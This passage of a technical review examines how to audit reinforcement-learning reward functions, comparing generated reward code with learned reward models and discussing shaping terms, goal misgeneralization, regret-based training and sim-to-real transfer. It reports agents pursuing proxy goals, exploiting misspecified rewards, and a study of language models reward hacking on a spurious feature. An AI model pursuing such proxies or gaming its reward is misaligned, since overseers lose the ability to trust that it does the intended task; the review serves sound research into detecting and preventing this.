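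He therefore advises writing the task's reward without any shaping and adding shaping as a separate function. People rarely do this either. Of the 19 driving papers, 13 used shaping. Knox and his colleagues examined eight of those in full. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping at all. Generated programs have the same problem, but a prompt could easily ask for two separate functions, so that an auditor would at least know which terms to check for side effects.

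### From the best behaviour to the trained agent

The agent that trained on the rotation reward did not hold the object just short of the target. Its score reached 9.29 consecutive successes, and its average rotation reward never rose above 0.36 per step, far below the 0.98 it could have earned by holding still. The reward keeps increasing up to exact alignment, so an agent that gets better at turning the object probably moves it into the range that counts as success. To stop short, the agent would have to learn that taking a slightly higher reward now makes it lose much more reward later. An auditor who relied on the calculation would have wrongly predicted that this policy would fail.

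Another program for the same task looks even worse on paper. It calls the sum of products x a distance, although x is highest when the quaternions match. It then replaces x with the smaller of x and 1 − x, and a comment gives the range of the result as 0 to 1. The true range is −1 to 0.5. The rotation factor, exp(−0.5 × result), takes these values:

- 1 when the object is aligned with the target and the signs match.
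- 1.65 when it is aligned and the signs are opposite.
- 1 when it is half a turn away from the target.

This program trained a much better policy than the human-written reward did, even though the two rewards were negatively correlated. A reader who checked these three values might well discard the program, because it gives the same reward for a correct alignment as for an object half a turn away.

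The slope of the reward may explain this. The factor increases towards x = 1 when x is above 0.5, and towards x = −1 when x is below 0.5. Both ends are correct alignments, so a small turn that raises the factor also brings the object closer to a correct alignment in one direction of rotation or the other. The program avoids the fault in the main example, apparently by accident. Ma and colleagues present it as evidence that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition, but the program's false comment and misnamed variable make luck at least as plausible an explanation.

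What an agent learns also depends on the learning algorithm. According to Knox's slides, Booth and colleagues found that a reward function that gives the best performance in one learning context (including the algorithm, its settings and the tasks) can be suboptimal in another. A designer who adjusts a reward until one algorithm does well may therefore overfit the reward to that algorithm. Neither the text of a program nor the weights of a reward model specify the learning context.

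In Wang and colleagues' DoorKey experiments, the reward program largely decided whether training succeeded. But that doesn't mean an auditor can predict the result of training by reading the program. To find out what a reward produces, an auditor has to train a policy and watch it, whether the reward is code or a neural network.

### What learned reward models can and can't capture

Code can express only what somebody, or a language model, can define in terms of the available variables. A learned reward model can start from judgements that people find easy to make and hard to define. In the standard method, people watch pairs of recorded trajectories and pick the one they prefer. If the model gives the two trajectories total rewards of G₁ and G₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

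exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

If one option's total reward is 1 higher than another's, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose it. If the difference is 3, the predicted chance is 95%. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit people's choices.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, trained reward models for Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. Models trained with a new objective were better than those trained in the standard way at capturing distinct driving styles that matched different preferences. A person can recognize a driving style without knowing which speeds, gaps and racing lines define it, but a programmer would have to specify all of these. A learned model may therefore be closer to the intended objective, even though it is harder to read than code.

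In the same paper, Muslimani and colleagues also prove a theorem that shows a weakness of learning rewards from comparisons. If the preferences contain no errors, a reward function is optimal for their training objective exactly when it ranks every pair in the data as the person did. Two models that rank all the training pairs correctly are therefore equally good by that objective, however much they differ on other trajectories. The theorem holds in a mathematical limit and assumes that the model can represent at least one reward function that ranks every pair correctly.

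Suppose a reward model is trained on people's comparisons of DoorKey recordings in which the door is always locked. One possible model rewards only reaching the goal, while another also rewards picking up the key. If both rank every pair correctly, they fit the training data equally well. The key bonus would be a single visible line in a program, but in a neural network an auditor would have to suspect the bonus and test for it.

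In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) found that reward models could predict preferences on test data very accurately and still produce poor policies. Irrelevant features that correlated with the preferred behaviour made this worse, as did errors in the stated preferences. A reward model can therefore learn a proxy before the agent is trained.

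Auditors can inspect a learned reward model with tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used these maps and found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment. The maps can therefore reveal real faults, but they also often highlighted irrelevant changes in the reward. They don't show the formula the model computes, so an auditor can't use them for the kind of calculation that exposed the faulty angular velocity penalty.

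### Tests that work on any reward

An auditor can test a reward without reading it, by checking whether it ranks trajectories as people do. Knox considers this the most powerful method he knows for finding faults. In his example, one car makes good progress and then crashes halfway to its destination, while another stays parked. If a reward gives 1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for a crash, the crashed drive earns 3 and the parked car earns 0, so the reward wrongly ranks the crash higher. In the 2023 review, seven of the nine published driving rewards that allowed this comparison had the same fault.

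A reward that passes this test may still accept too much risk. Knox therefore calculates an indifference point, the chance of a safe arrival at which the reward values driving and staying parked equally. One of the reviewed rewards, for crossing intersections, gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. Ignoring the small cost per step, the indifference point p solves

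p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10 = 0

which gives p = 10/11. The agent would rather drive than stay parked as long as its chance of a collision is below one in eleven. The cost per step makes the agent even less patient, since a car that waits keeps losing reward. Knox converts such figures into kilometres per collision so that people can compare them with the records of human drivers, including drunk teenagers.

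He also lists some simpler checks. One is whether the learning algorithm clips rewards. If it limits them to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes a penalty of 1 and no longer outweighs a reward of 1 for arriving. Another is whether the reward omits something people care about, since the agent may then cause damage that doesn't lower its reward.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of rankings into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An auditor collects pairs that a person has ranked and calculates how the reward ranks them. If P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the score is

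(P − Q) / (P + Q)

with a correction for ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

In one of the paper's examples, safe driving has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. Driving with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than take that risk, but agrees with the reward's ranking of the other five pairs of options. The score is then (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. To fix the disagreement, the designer has to set the return for a crash below −90.

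Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the interaction never ends and all the trajectories or gambles start from the same distribution of states. This makes the score useful for auditing shaped programs, because harmless shaping doesn't change it and harmful terms can show up in it, but only if the auditor includes the right cases. A test on DoorKey levels with locked doors may not reveal the problem with the key bonus, while a single comparison in the open-door level does, because the reward ranks the detour to the key above the direct route.

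Other methods measure the distance between two reward functions. The best known is EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021. It first converts each reward into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. Because of the conversion, EPIC doesn't mistake potential-based shaping for a real difference, as the plain correlation between Eureka's rewards and the experts' rewards can. Its main limitation, as Muslimani and colleagues point out, is that the auditor needs a trusted reward to compare with, and designers often don't have one.

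All of these tests need only the reward's outputs, so they work equally well on code and on learned models. Code mainly helps the auditor choose which cases to test. An auditor who reads "bonus for picking up the key" may think of testing a level in which the key is useless. With a learned model, the auditor has to guess which features the model has learned to reward.

### How well people judge rewards they can read

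Studies of human reward designers suggest that reading a reward function isn't enough to audit it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that trial and error was the norm. They also watched experts design rewards, and the experts typically judged how good each situation was and rewarded it accordingly. But rewards that look sensible individually can together specify the wrong task. An auditor who checks a program term by term would make the same mistake.

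The 2025 study of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient tested whether this score helps people choose between finished reward functions. Eleven practitioners compared reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent has to eat but can do so only when it isn't thirsty. With the score, they picked rewards that trained successful policies 41% more often than when they had only the reward functions. They also reported less mental effort, and 82% preferred having the score.

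The task in the 2026 study was harder. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, adjusted the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They could read descriptions and pseudocode for all eight terms. They also watched 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences and saw the return that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the alignment score. Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final reward.

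Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the participant had seen the score and in 20% when the participant had not. The 20% figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five participants, an error that large is possible only if almost all the successes came from one person's reward and the other four rewards failed almost completely. Those four participants understood reinforcement learning, could read every term and could see how their weights ranked the clips.

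The study is small, and the difference between the groups is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). The participants also couldn't check their work by training agents, as designers normally would, but an auditor who only reads a reward is in much the same position. The score didn't make the work quick, since participants who had it still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

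The participants' difficulties show that people can misjudge a reward they can read. Neither experiment included a learned reward model, so we don't know whether the participants would have done worse with one. Researchers could test this by planting the same fault in a reward program and in a learned model, then counting how many auditors find it in each.

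## Whether shaping terms become goals that outlast a change of conditions

An auditor who understands every line of a reward program still can't tell from it what a trained policy will do in new conditions. The worry about shaping terms is that each one may leave the policy with a goal of its own. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A shaping term pays for some feature, such as holding the key.
2. In training, that feature goes with success.
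3. The policy learns to seek the feature, perhaps before it learns to seek success, because the payment comes sooner.
4. After a distribution shift, the feature and success come apart.
5. The policy still competently seeks the feature.

A shaping term becomes a lasting goal only if all five steps hold, and there is an objection to each.

### Where the argument can fail

Some shaping terms don't reward the feature they are named for. One of Eureka's programs has a penalty on fast spinning that nearly vanishes at high speed. Other terms subtract the reward they gave earlier, as a potential-based key bonus does by the end of the episode. But most bonuses and distance terms in generated programs reward the feature they are named for and don't subtract that reward later. A misnamed term still rewards something, so it could leave the policy with a goal, though not the one a reader would expect.

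Not every rewarded feature correlates with success. The forward-step bonus in DoorKey rewarded an agent for walking in circles while it failed the task. But a reward program with such a term usually has a low success rate, so a search such as Eureka's discards it. The terms that remain are mostly those whose features correlate with success in training.

The step about learning is the most doubtful. When every training door is locked, "fetch the key" and "fetch the key if the door is locked" do equally well, so success in training doesn't show which rule the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect policies to learn proxies that are simpler or denser than the intended objective, or that better fit the network's built-in biases. "Fetch the key" is the simpler rule, and a key bonus also makes it denser.

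Under many changes of conditions, the agent still needs the rewarded feature to succeed. If the floor becomes slippery, for example, it still needs the key. The argument applies only to changes that let the agent succeed without the feature, such as a door that is already open. A designer who could list all of these changes in advance could include them in training, so the danger comes from the ones nobody anticipated.

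Finally, the agent may lack the capability to act well in the new conditions. An agent that has never seen an open door without holding a key might turn in place until time runs out. Langosco and colleagues regard varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because agents trained on too few situations tend to memorize sequences of actions that fail elsewhere. Varied training therefore makes a policy more competent in new conditions, but it corrects a wrong goal only if it includes situations where pursuing that goal reduces reward.

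### What the agent learns first

Shaping terms usually give reward long before the agent first succeeds, so the agent may first learn to seek the features they reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether early goals have a lasting effect. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent on eight different second goals, which gave them 96 more agents. They put every agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

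The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairings they had held back. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even those the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than they otherwise would have.

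A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the sum reaches 4.

| Training | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 to each of its features. Red keeps its value because nothing in that stage penalizes it.

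An agent that learned to seek keys for a bonus might likewise go on seeking them after the designer removes the bonus, but the analogy is loose. Brown and Young trained on one goal after another, whereas shaping terms normally add reward throughout training. Their episodes also ended when the agent reached the object, but an agent with the key still has to reach the goal. Brown and Young used only one network design and trained each agent only once. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the choices almost as well as the full model, so their results are better evidence that old values persist than that a feature gains much from coming first.

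### Three agents at an open door

Take the DoorKey level with the open door again. With a reward for the goal alone, the direct route is worth 0.904 and the detour by way of the key 0.818, but a one-time key bonus of 0.2 raises the detour to 1.008. Three different agents might all fetch the useless key here:

| Agent | Reward in training | Trained with open doors? | Fault if it fetches the key |
|---|---|---|---|
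| Re-optimized | Goal and key bonus | Yes | Misspecification |
| Frozen, with bonus | Goal and key bonus | No | Possibly both faults |
| Frozen, success only | Goal | No | Goal misgeneralization |

The re-optimized agent does what its reward favours, and the agent trained on success alone does not.

The frozen agent trained with the bonus is harder to classify. Its reward program would score the detour above the direct route, which suggests misspecification. But the agent never earned that reward at an open door, so the reward the program would give there can't have shaped its behaviour. If the designer deletes the bonus after training, the same policy makes the same detour, which now scores 0.818 against 0.904 for the direct route and looks like misgeneralization. Whether 0.818 is low enough to count as misgeneralization is also unclear, since Langosco and colleagues require a low reward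 but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, do not formally define one.

An experimenter can identify the re-optimized agent by changing the detour's value. With the key still five steps away, a 34-step detour is worth slightly less than the direct route even with the bonus, so an agent optimal for the reward should stop fetching the key at that length. It should also stop if the experimenter deletes the bonus and trains it further. There is no reason to expect a frozen policy to change its behaviour at exactly 34 steps, and deleting the bonus can't affect it because it no longer learns from rewards.

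The experimenter needs to compare two groups of agents, one trained with the bonus and one without, because no single observation of behaviour can distinguish the two frozen agents. Every agent in both groups must succeed on locked-door levels. If the agents trained with the bonus fetch useless keys more often, the bonus contributes to the problem. The groups have to be fairly large. If 8 of 10 agents trained with the bonus fetched the key, compared with 4 of 10 trained without it, the difference could be luck (p = 0.17 in a two-sided exact test). The same proportions would be convincing with 30 agents per group.

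The agent sees only a patch of seven by seven tiles, so the open door in the test levels must be in view from the start. Otherwise, fetching the key is a sensible precaution. It would also help to include levels in which the key is visible but out of reach. A policy that treats the key as a useful extra should walk to the goal without it, while one that always seeks the key first would keep trying until time runs out. The second policy would lose the whole 0.904, rather than the 0.086 lost by making the detour.

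### Agents that collected keys without a key bonus

Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment close to the success-only case. In their maze game, Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key to open each chest and uses it up in doing so. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for collecting keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes reversed that ratio.

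In the test mazes, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half the keys were useful. Sometimes an agent left the remaining chests shut and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen for the keys it already held. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agents learned it partly because keys give more frequent feedback than chests.

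The reward had no term for keys, so removing shaping terms from a reward program does not remove the proxies they might have created. An agent can still adopt any necessary intermediate step in its task as a proxy.

The learning algorithm may help to create it. Langosco and colleagues used PPO, which trains two networks: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return V(s) still to come from each state. PPO reinforces actions according to how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated. For a single step, the difference is

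δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a half-trained DoorKey agent reaches the goal 10% of the time from states without the key and 40% of the time from states with it. If we ignore discounting, the critic's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when the agent picks up the key. That gives a δ of 0.3 without any bonus, which is more than the key bonus of 0.2. The γV(s′) − V(s) part of δ has the form of a potential-based shaping term, with the critic's estimate as the potential. So once an agent has had some successes, its critic gives it a dense signal in favour of picking up the key. A written bonus matters most before the first success, when the critic has no successes to learn from.

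However, the critic does not reliably show what the policy will pursue. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor walked on through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got there. The researchers call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

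Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels largely fixed the problem. Agents pursued it far more often in the test, and more randomization helped further. A maze where a mouse has to find cheese required more variation. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner went to that corner in the test. Agents trained with the cheese spread over a small region near the corner still used its location as a cue, and this continued until the region was quite large.

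It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models. All the training data was correct, but position correlated with reward, and the models came to pursue that spurious feature. Further training without the bias reversed the change, though unevenly.

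### A goal or a habit

An agent that fetches a useless key may not have keys as a goal. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent's own behaviour can create misleading correlations. In its example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a T-shaped maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour. The agent gets a reward of 1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step.

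In a maze used by Suau and colleagues, a well-trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. It can then choose the right goal from its position, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. When Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, agents slipped from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the right goal, so their returns fell.

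Something similar could happen in DoorKey. An agent can unlock the door and put the key down again, so ordinary training can include states where the door is open and the key is on the floor. A successful policy almost never does that, so once the policy has settled, the agent encounters open doors only while holding the key and may never learn what to do at one without it. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same phenomenon, describes this as a problem of generalizing to other trajectories within the same environment. A key bonus could make this problem worse by getting the agent to fetch the key earlier in training, even if the agent never comes to value keys for their own sake.

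Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour. They calculate how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and how probable it is if the agent follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, averaged over many such rules. Goal misgeneralization requires that the agent get a low reward and that its path be more probable under the first assumption.

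On a simple grid, the method correctly classified a path to the goal's old location as goal-directed and a lost agent's path as not goal-directed. But the researchers scripted those paths rather than taking them from trained policies, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. DoorKey is a hard case for such a method because the key's position changes every episode, so any successful policy must be able to find it. The rule "go to the key unless you are holding it" is both a fixed rule and a competent way to pursue keys.

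### When a dense term helps

Shaping can also help keep an agent from learning a proxy goal. If agents learn whichever goal is most densely rewarded and easiest to learn, a dense reward term for the intended feature should make that feature easier to learn than the proxies. In CoinRun, for example, a designer could add a reward for getting closer to the coin.

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, however, the new term rewards going right just as much as getting closer to the coin, because the two are the same. Once some levels have the coin elsewhere, the term penalizes every step away from it, whereas under the original reward the agent only misses the reward of 10 for the coin. A dense term might therefore correct the goal with even fewer such levels than the original reward, although Langosco and colleagues did not test this.

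Better wording in the program can't make up for missing situations. Compare two versions of the DoorKey bonus:

- 0.2 for the first time the agent picks up the key.
- 0.2 for the first time the agent picks up the key, if the door is locked.

An auditor should prefer the second version because it leaves the direct route as the best one in open-door levels. But if the door is locked at the start of every training level, the agent can't open it before picking up the key, so both versions give the same rewards throughout training. With the same random seed, they would produce identical policies. The improvement matters only if the agent trains in some open-door levels or a planner uses the reward directly.

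If two goals fit the training levels equally well, the information about which one was intended has to come from somewhere else. Armstrong and colleagues gave their system unrewarded images from 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins. It produced two candidate rewards that both fit the training levels, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without the person's choice, got it in 65.42%. The method is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check these results.

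### Rare situations and regret

Situations that separate the goals may not correct the policy if they are too rare in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average return over the training levels. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy whose average return is within a small amount ε of the best possible.

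As before, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, β is their share after the shift, and C is the margin by which pursuing the proxy can fall short on them. The first theorem is that if α is no greater than ε, some policy that is good enough for training pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift and falls more than βC short of the best return there. The policy in the proof pursues the proxy everywhere. In training, it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy, not that it will.

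Proxy goals that lose little reward are especially hard to train away. Suppose 10% of DoorKey training levels have an open door and the reward is for the goal alone. A policy that always fetches the key loses about 0.086 in each open-door level, or 0.1 × 0.086 = 0.0086 per level on average, which is less than 1% of the return. Training might easily fail to remove the detour when the loss is that small. The detour does little harm in these levels, but the same policy could do much worse if the key were out of reach.

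Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend a different objective, minimax expected regret. A policy's regret on a level is the best return achievable there minus the return the policy gets. An adversary chooses levels to maximize this regret, and the policy is trained to minimize it. If a policy ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary picks levels with the cheese elsewhere until the policy changes.

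Their second theorem is that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible has a return within ε of the best after any shift among the permitted levels. They assume that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal on every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after the shift.

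The guarantee also depends on the stated assumption that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. A plain key bonus violates this assumption. In the open-door level, the shaped reward gives 1.008 for the detour and 0.904 for the direct route, so going straight to the goal has a regret of 0.104. An adversary that used this reward would pick open-door levels, which would train the agent to fetch useless keys. Ordinary training with more open-door levels would have the same effect. Adding varied situations therefore helps only if the reward is correct in them.

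Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three grid mazes: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the proxy from the true goal from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. With ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, agents pursued the proxy in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. Because the threshold differed between mazes, the 2% from CoinRun may not hold generally.

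The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train on them more often. In the corner maze, all of them produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The strongest method, which also edits levels to create similar ones, worked in all three mazes at every α above zero when it had the exact best return for each level. When there were no distinguishing levels, it worked only if its edits could create some.

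The best possible return on a level is rarely known exactly outside small test environments. The more realistic methods estimated it as the highest return that any attempt at the level had achieved so far. In Keys and Chests, an agent with the wrong goal seldom gets a high return by chance on a level with few chests, so this estimate is often too low and makes the regret look smaller than it is. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

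### Whether a policy pursues its reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against assuming that a policy trained with methods such as PPO will want the reward it gets from a shaping term. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its tendencies to recognize, pick up and bin rubbish, but doesn't necessarily make it care about the reward itself.

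Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He argues that training selects for high reward but equally for everything that goes along with it, so selection for reward is not by itself a reason to expect such agents. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. Turner also notes that shaping is an obvious exception to the common view that rewards express what the designer ultimately values, since nobody who writes a key bonus wants keys for their own sake.

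On this view, a key bonus doesn't automatically give the policy the goal of collecting bonuses, or even keys. But it can strengthen a tendency to fetch keys, and that tendency can persist when the bonus is gone. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs. success metrics* draws a related distinction between the states an agent tries to bring about and the measure by which training judges it. If the agent stops learning when training ends, it only chooses actions from then on. The key bonus was part of the measure, and holding the key may or may not have become a state the agent tries to bring about.

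Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, because any small gap between the reward and the task gives the first policy an advantage. He concluded that training should favour that policy. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, preferred the weaker claim that an agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Gwern also disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

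Part of the disagreement depends on the kind of system. The planner in Language to Rewards optimizes the reward directly, including its shaping terms. A DoorKey policy sees a small picture of the board and has no access to the reward, so it can only respond to things like keys and doors. The Keys and Chests agents pursued keys even though they had never been directly rewarded for collecting them. Christiano's argument is stronger for an agent that can read and understand its own reward program, because that agent could work out what each term rewards and act accordingly.

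## Evidence from changed conditions and ways to limit the risk

When engineers move a policy from a simulator to a physical robot, many conditions change at once. The floor grips differently, the motors are stronger or weaker, and collisions don't happen quite as the simulator calculates them. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) trained policies in simulation on rewards written by GPT-4, then ran them on real robots without further training. Its results are the closest available evidence on how well generated rewards work under a real distribution shift.

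### From the simulator to the robot

DrEureka extends Eureka, which assumes the agent will be used in the same simulator it trained in. In the main task, the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, has to run forward at 2 metres per second, and the fitness function measures only its speed. A policy can often raise such a score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. Eureka's search therefore tends to favour rewards that lack safety terms such as a penalty on motor torque. Engineers could add these terms to the finished program by hand, but a penalty that outweighs the other terms can make a robot too cautious to do its task.

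DrEureka puts a safety instruction in the prompt instead. For the Go1, it asks for steady, smooth movement, with the torso level and about 34 centimetres above the ground and the joints within their limits. Without this instruction, the final program was

reward = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25·(change in action) − 0.25·(rotation speed of the body)

where v is the forward speed. With the instruction, GPT-4 wrote a product of five factors:

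reward = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5·height error) × exp(−5·tilt error) × exp(−0.1·change in action) × L

L is 0 if any joint is beyond its limits and 1 otherwise. The first program does not use the height of the torso, but the second reduces the reward by 39% if the torso is 10 centimetres too low.

GPT-4 also multiplied the five factors, so a robot that stands still in perfect posture gets only e⁻² = 0.14 out of a possible 1. If GPT-4 had added them instead, standing still would earn 4.14 out of 5, and the robot would have little reason to run.

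The instruction changes what GPT-4 writes but not how the search scores the results. The fitness function gives 0.89 per step at a steady 1.83 metres per second, the average speed in simulation without the instruction, and 0.70 at 1.70 metres per second, the average with it. A search that had both programs among its candidates would therefore select the unsafe one.

The second half of DrEureka is domain randomization, an older technique that varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy can cope with conditions it hasn't met. DrEureka chooses the ranges within which the physics vary.

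1. It takes the policy trained on the best reward and runs it with one physical parameter changed at a time, such as friction or the robot's mass.
2. It records the lowest and highest values of each parameter at which the policy still meets a success criterion.
3. GPT-4 receives these limits, decides which parameters to vary and picks a range for each.
4. The system trains new policies with the physics varying within those ranges.

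The first policy worked at friction values from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 chose a range of 0.5 to 5 to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 propose 16 sets of ranges and used the robot to test policies trained with each set.

Across several real surfaces, DrEureka's policies ran 34% faster and travelled 20% further than policies trained with a human-written reward and human-chosen ranges. On a five-metre laboratory track, DrEureka's best set of ranges gave a speed of 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the human design. The researchers picked that set after testing all 16 on the robot, which biases the comparison in DrEureka's favour, but the average over the 16 was still 1.66.

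Most of the gain in speed seems to come from the physics ranges rather than the reward. When Ma and colleagues combined the generated reward with the human-chosen ranges, the robot ran at 1.35 metres per second, almost the same speed as with the human-written reward. But when GPT-4 chose the ranges without knowing what the first policy could handle, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, often triggering the motors' safety cut-off.

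To test the safety instruction, they compared policies trained without any randomization:

| Reward program | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 | 0.00 |

In simulation, the robot trained without the instruction ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

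### A wrong goal or lost competence

The robot's fall looks like a loss of competence. Langosco and colleagues' criterion, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* restates, requires goal-directed behaviour as well as low reward, and it is hard to name a goal that the robot was competently pursuing.

The dragging gait in simulation came from a different fault, a misspecified reward. The policy ran fast and earned a high reward in a way nobody wanted because the reward program had too few terms. The worry about shaping is that extra terms become goals, but here the extra terms, for posture and smooth movement, helped the policy keep working after the shift.

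DrEureka's shift from simulation to the real world couldn't have revealed much about lasting goals anyway. A level torso and smooth steps help a robot run in both settings, so no shaping term conflicts with success. A policy that valued good posture for its own sake would look the same as one that valued it only for running. The same applies to DrEureka's yoga ball demonstration, in which the Go1 balanced for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory. The simulator had modelled the soft ball as rigid, but the task in both settings was to stay on top of it.

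### Language-model feedback in a maze

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested a shift that separates a proxy from the intended goal. They used Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze. During training, the cheese was always within a region in the top right-hand corner, and they varied the size of that region. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

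The researchers paused training after two thirds of the planned steps and showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 recordings of the agent. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that the training mazes didn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare pairs of the recordings. They trained a neural network on GPT-4's preferences and used its output as the reward for the rest of training, which took place in the original mazes.

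The new reward improved test performance for seven region sizes and made no difference for three. It worked best at size 4 and didn't help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place. The network may have learned that running to an empty corner is bad, but the agent never saw an empty corner in the original mazes, so it never received that penalty.

The study is only indirect evidence about reward code, because GPT-4 supplied preferences for a learned reward model rather than writing a program, and there were no shaping terms whose effects could be measured. The more useful result for reward code may be that GPT-4 usually noticed the ambiguity when asked. A designer could show a language model a reward program and ask when each term would conflict with success.

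### The experiment that is missing

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained agents on generated reward code and then tested the frozen policies under changed conditions in which the code's reward terms favor different behavior. Some experiments come close. *RF-Agent*, for example, reports results on "out-of-distribution" tasks, such as making a simulated four-legged robot lie on its back, which were meant to be unfamiliar to the language model that wrote the rewards. But the system trained a new policy for each task, so no policy was tested under conditions different from those it was trained in.

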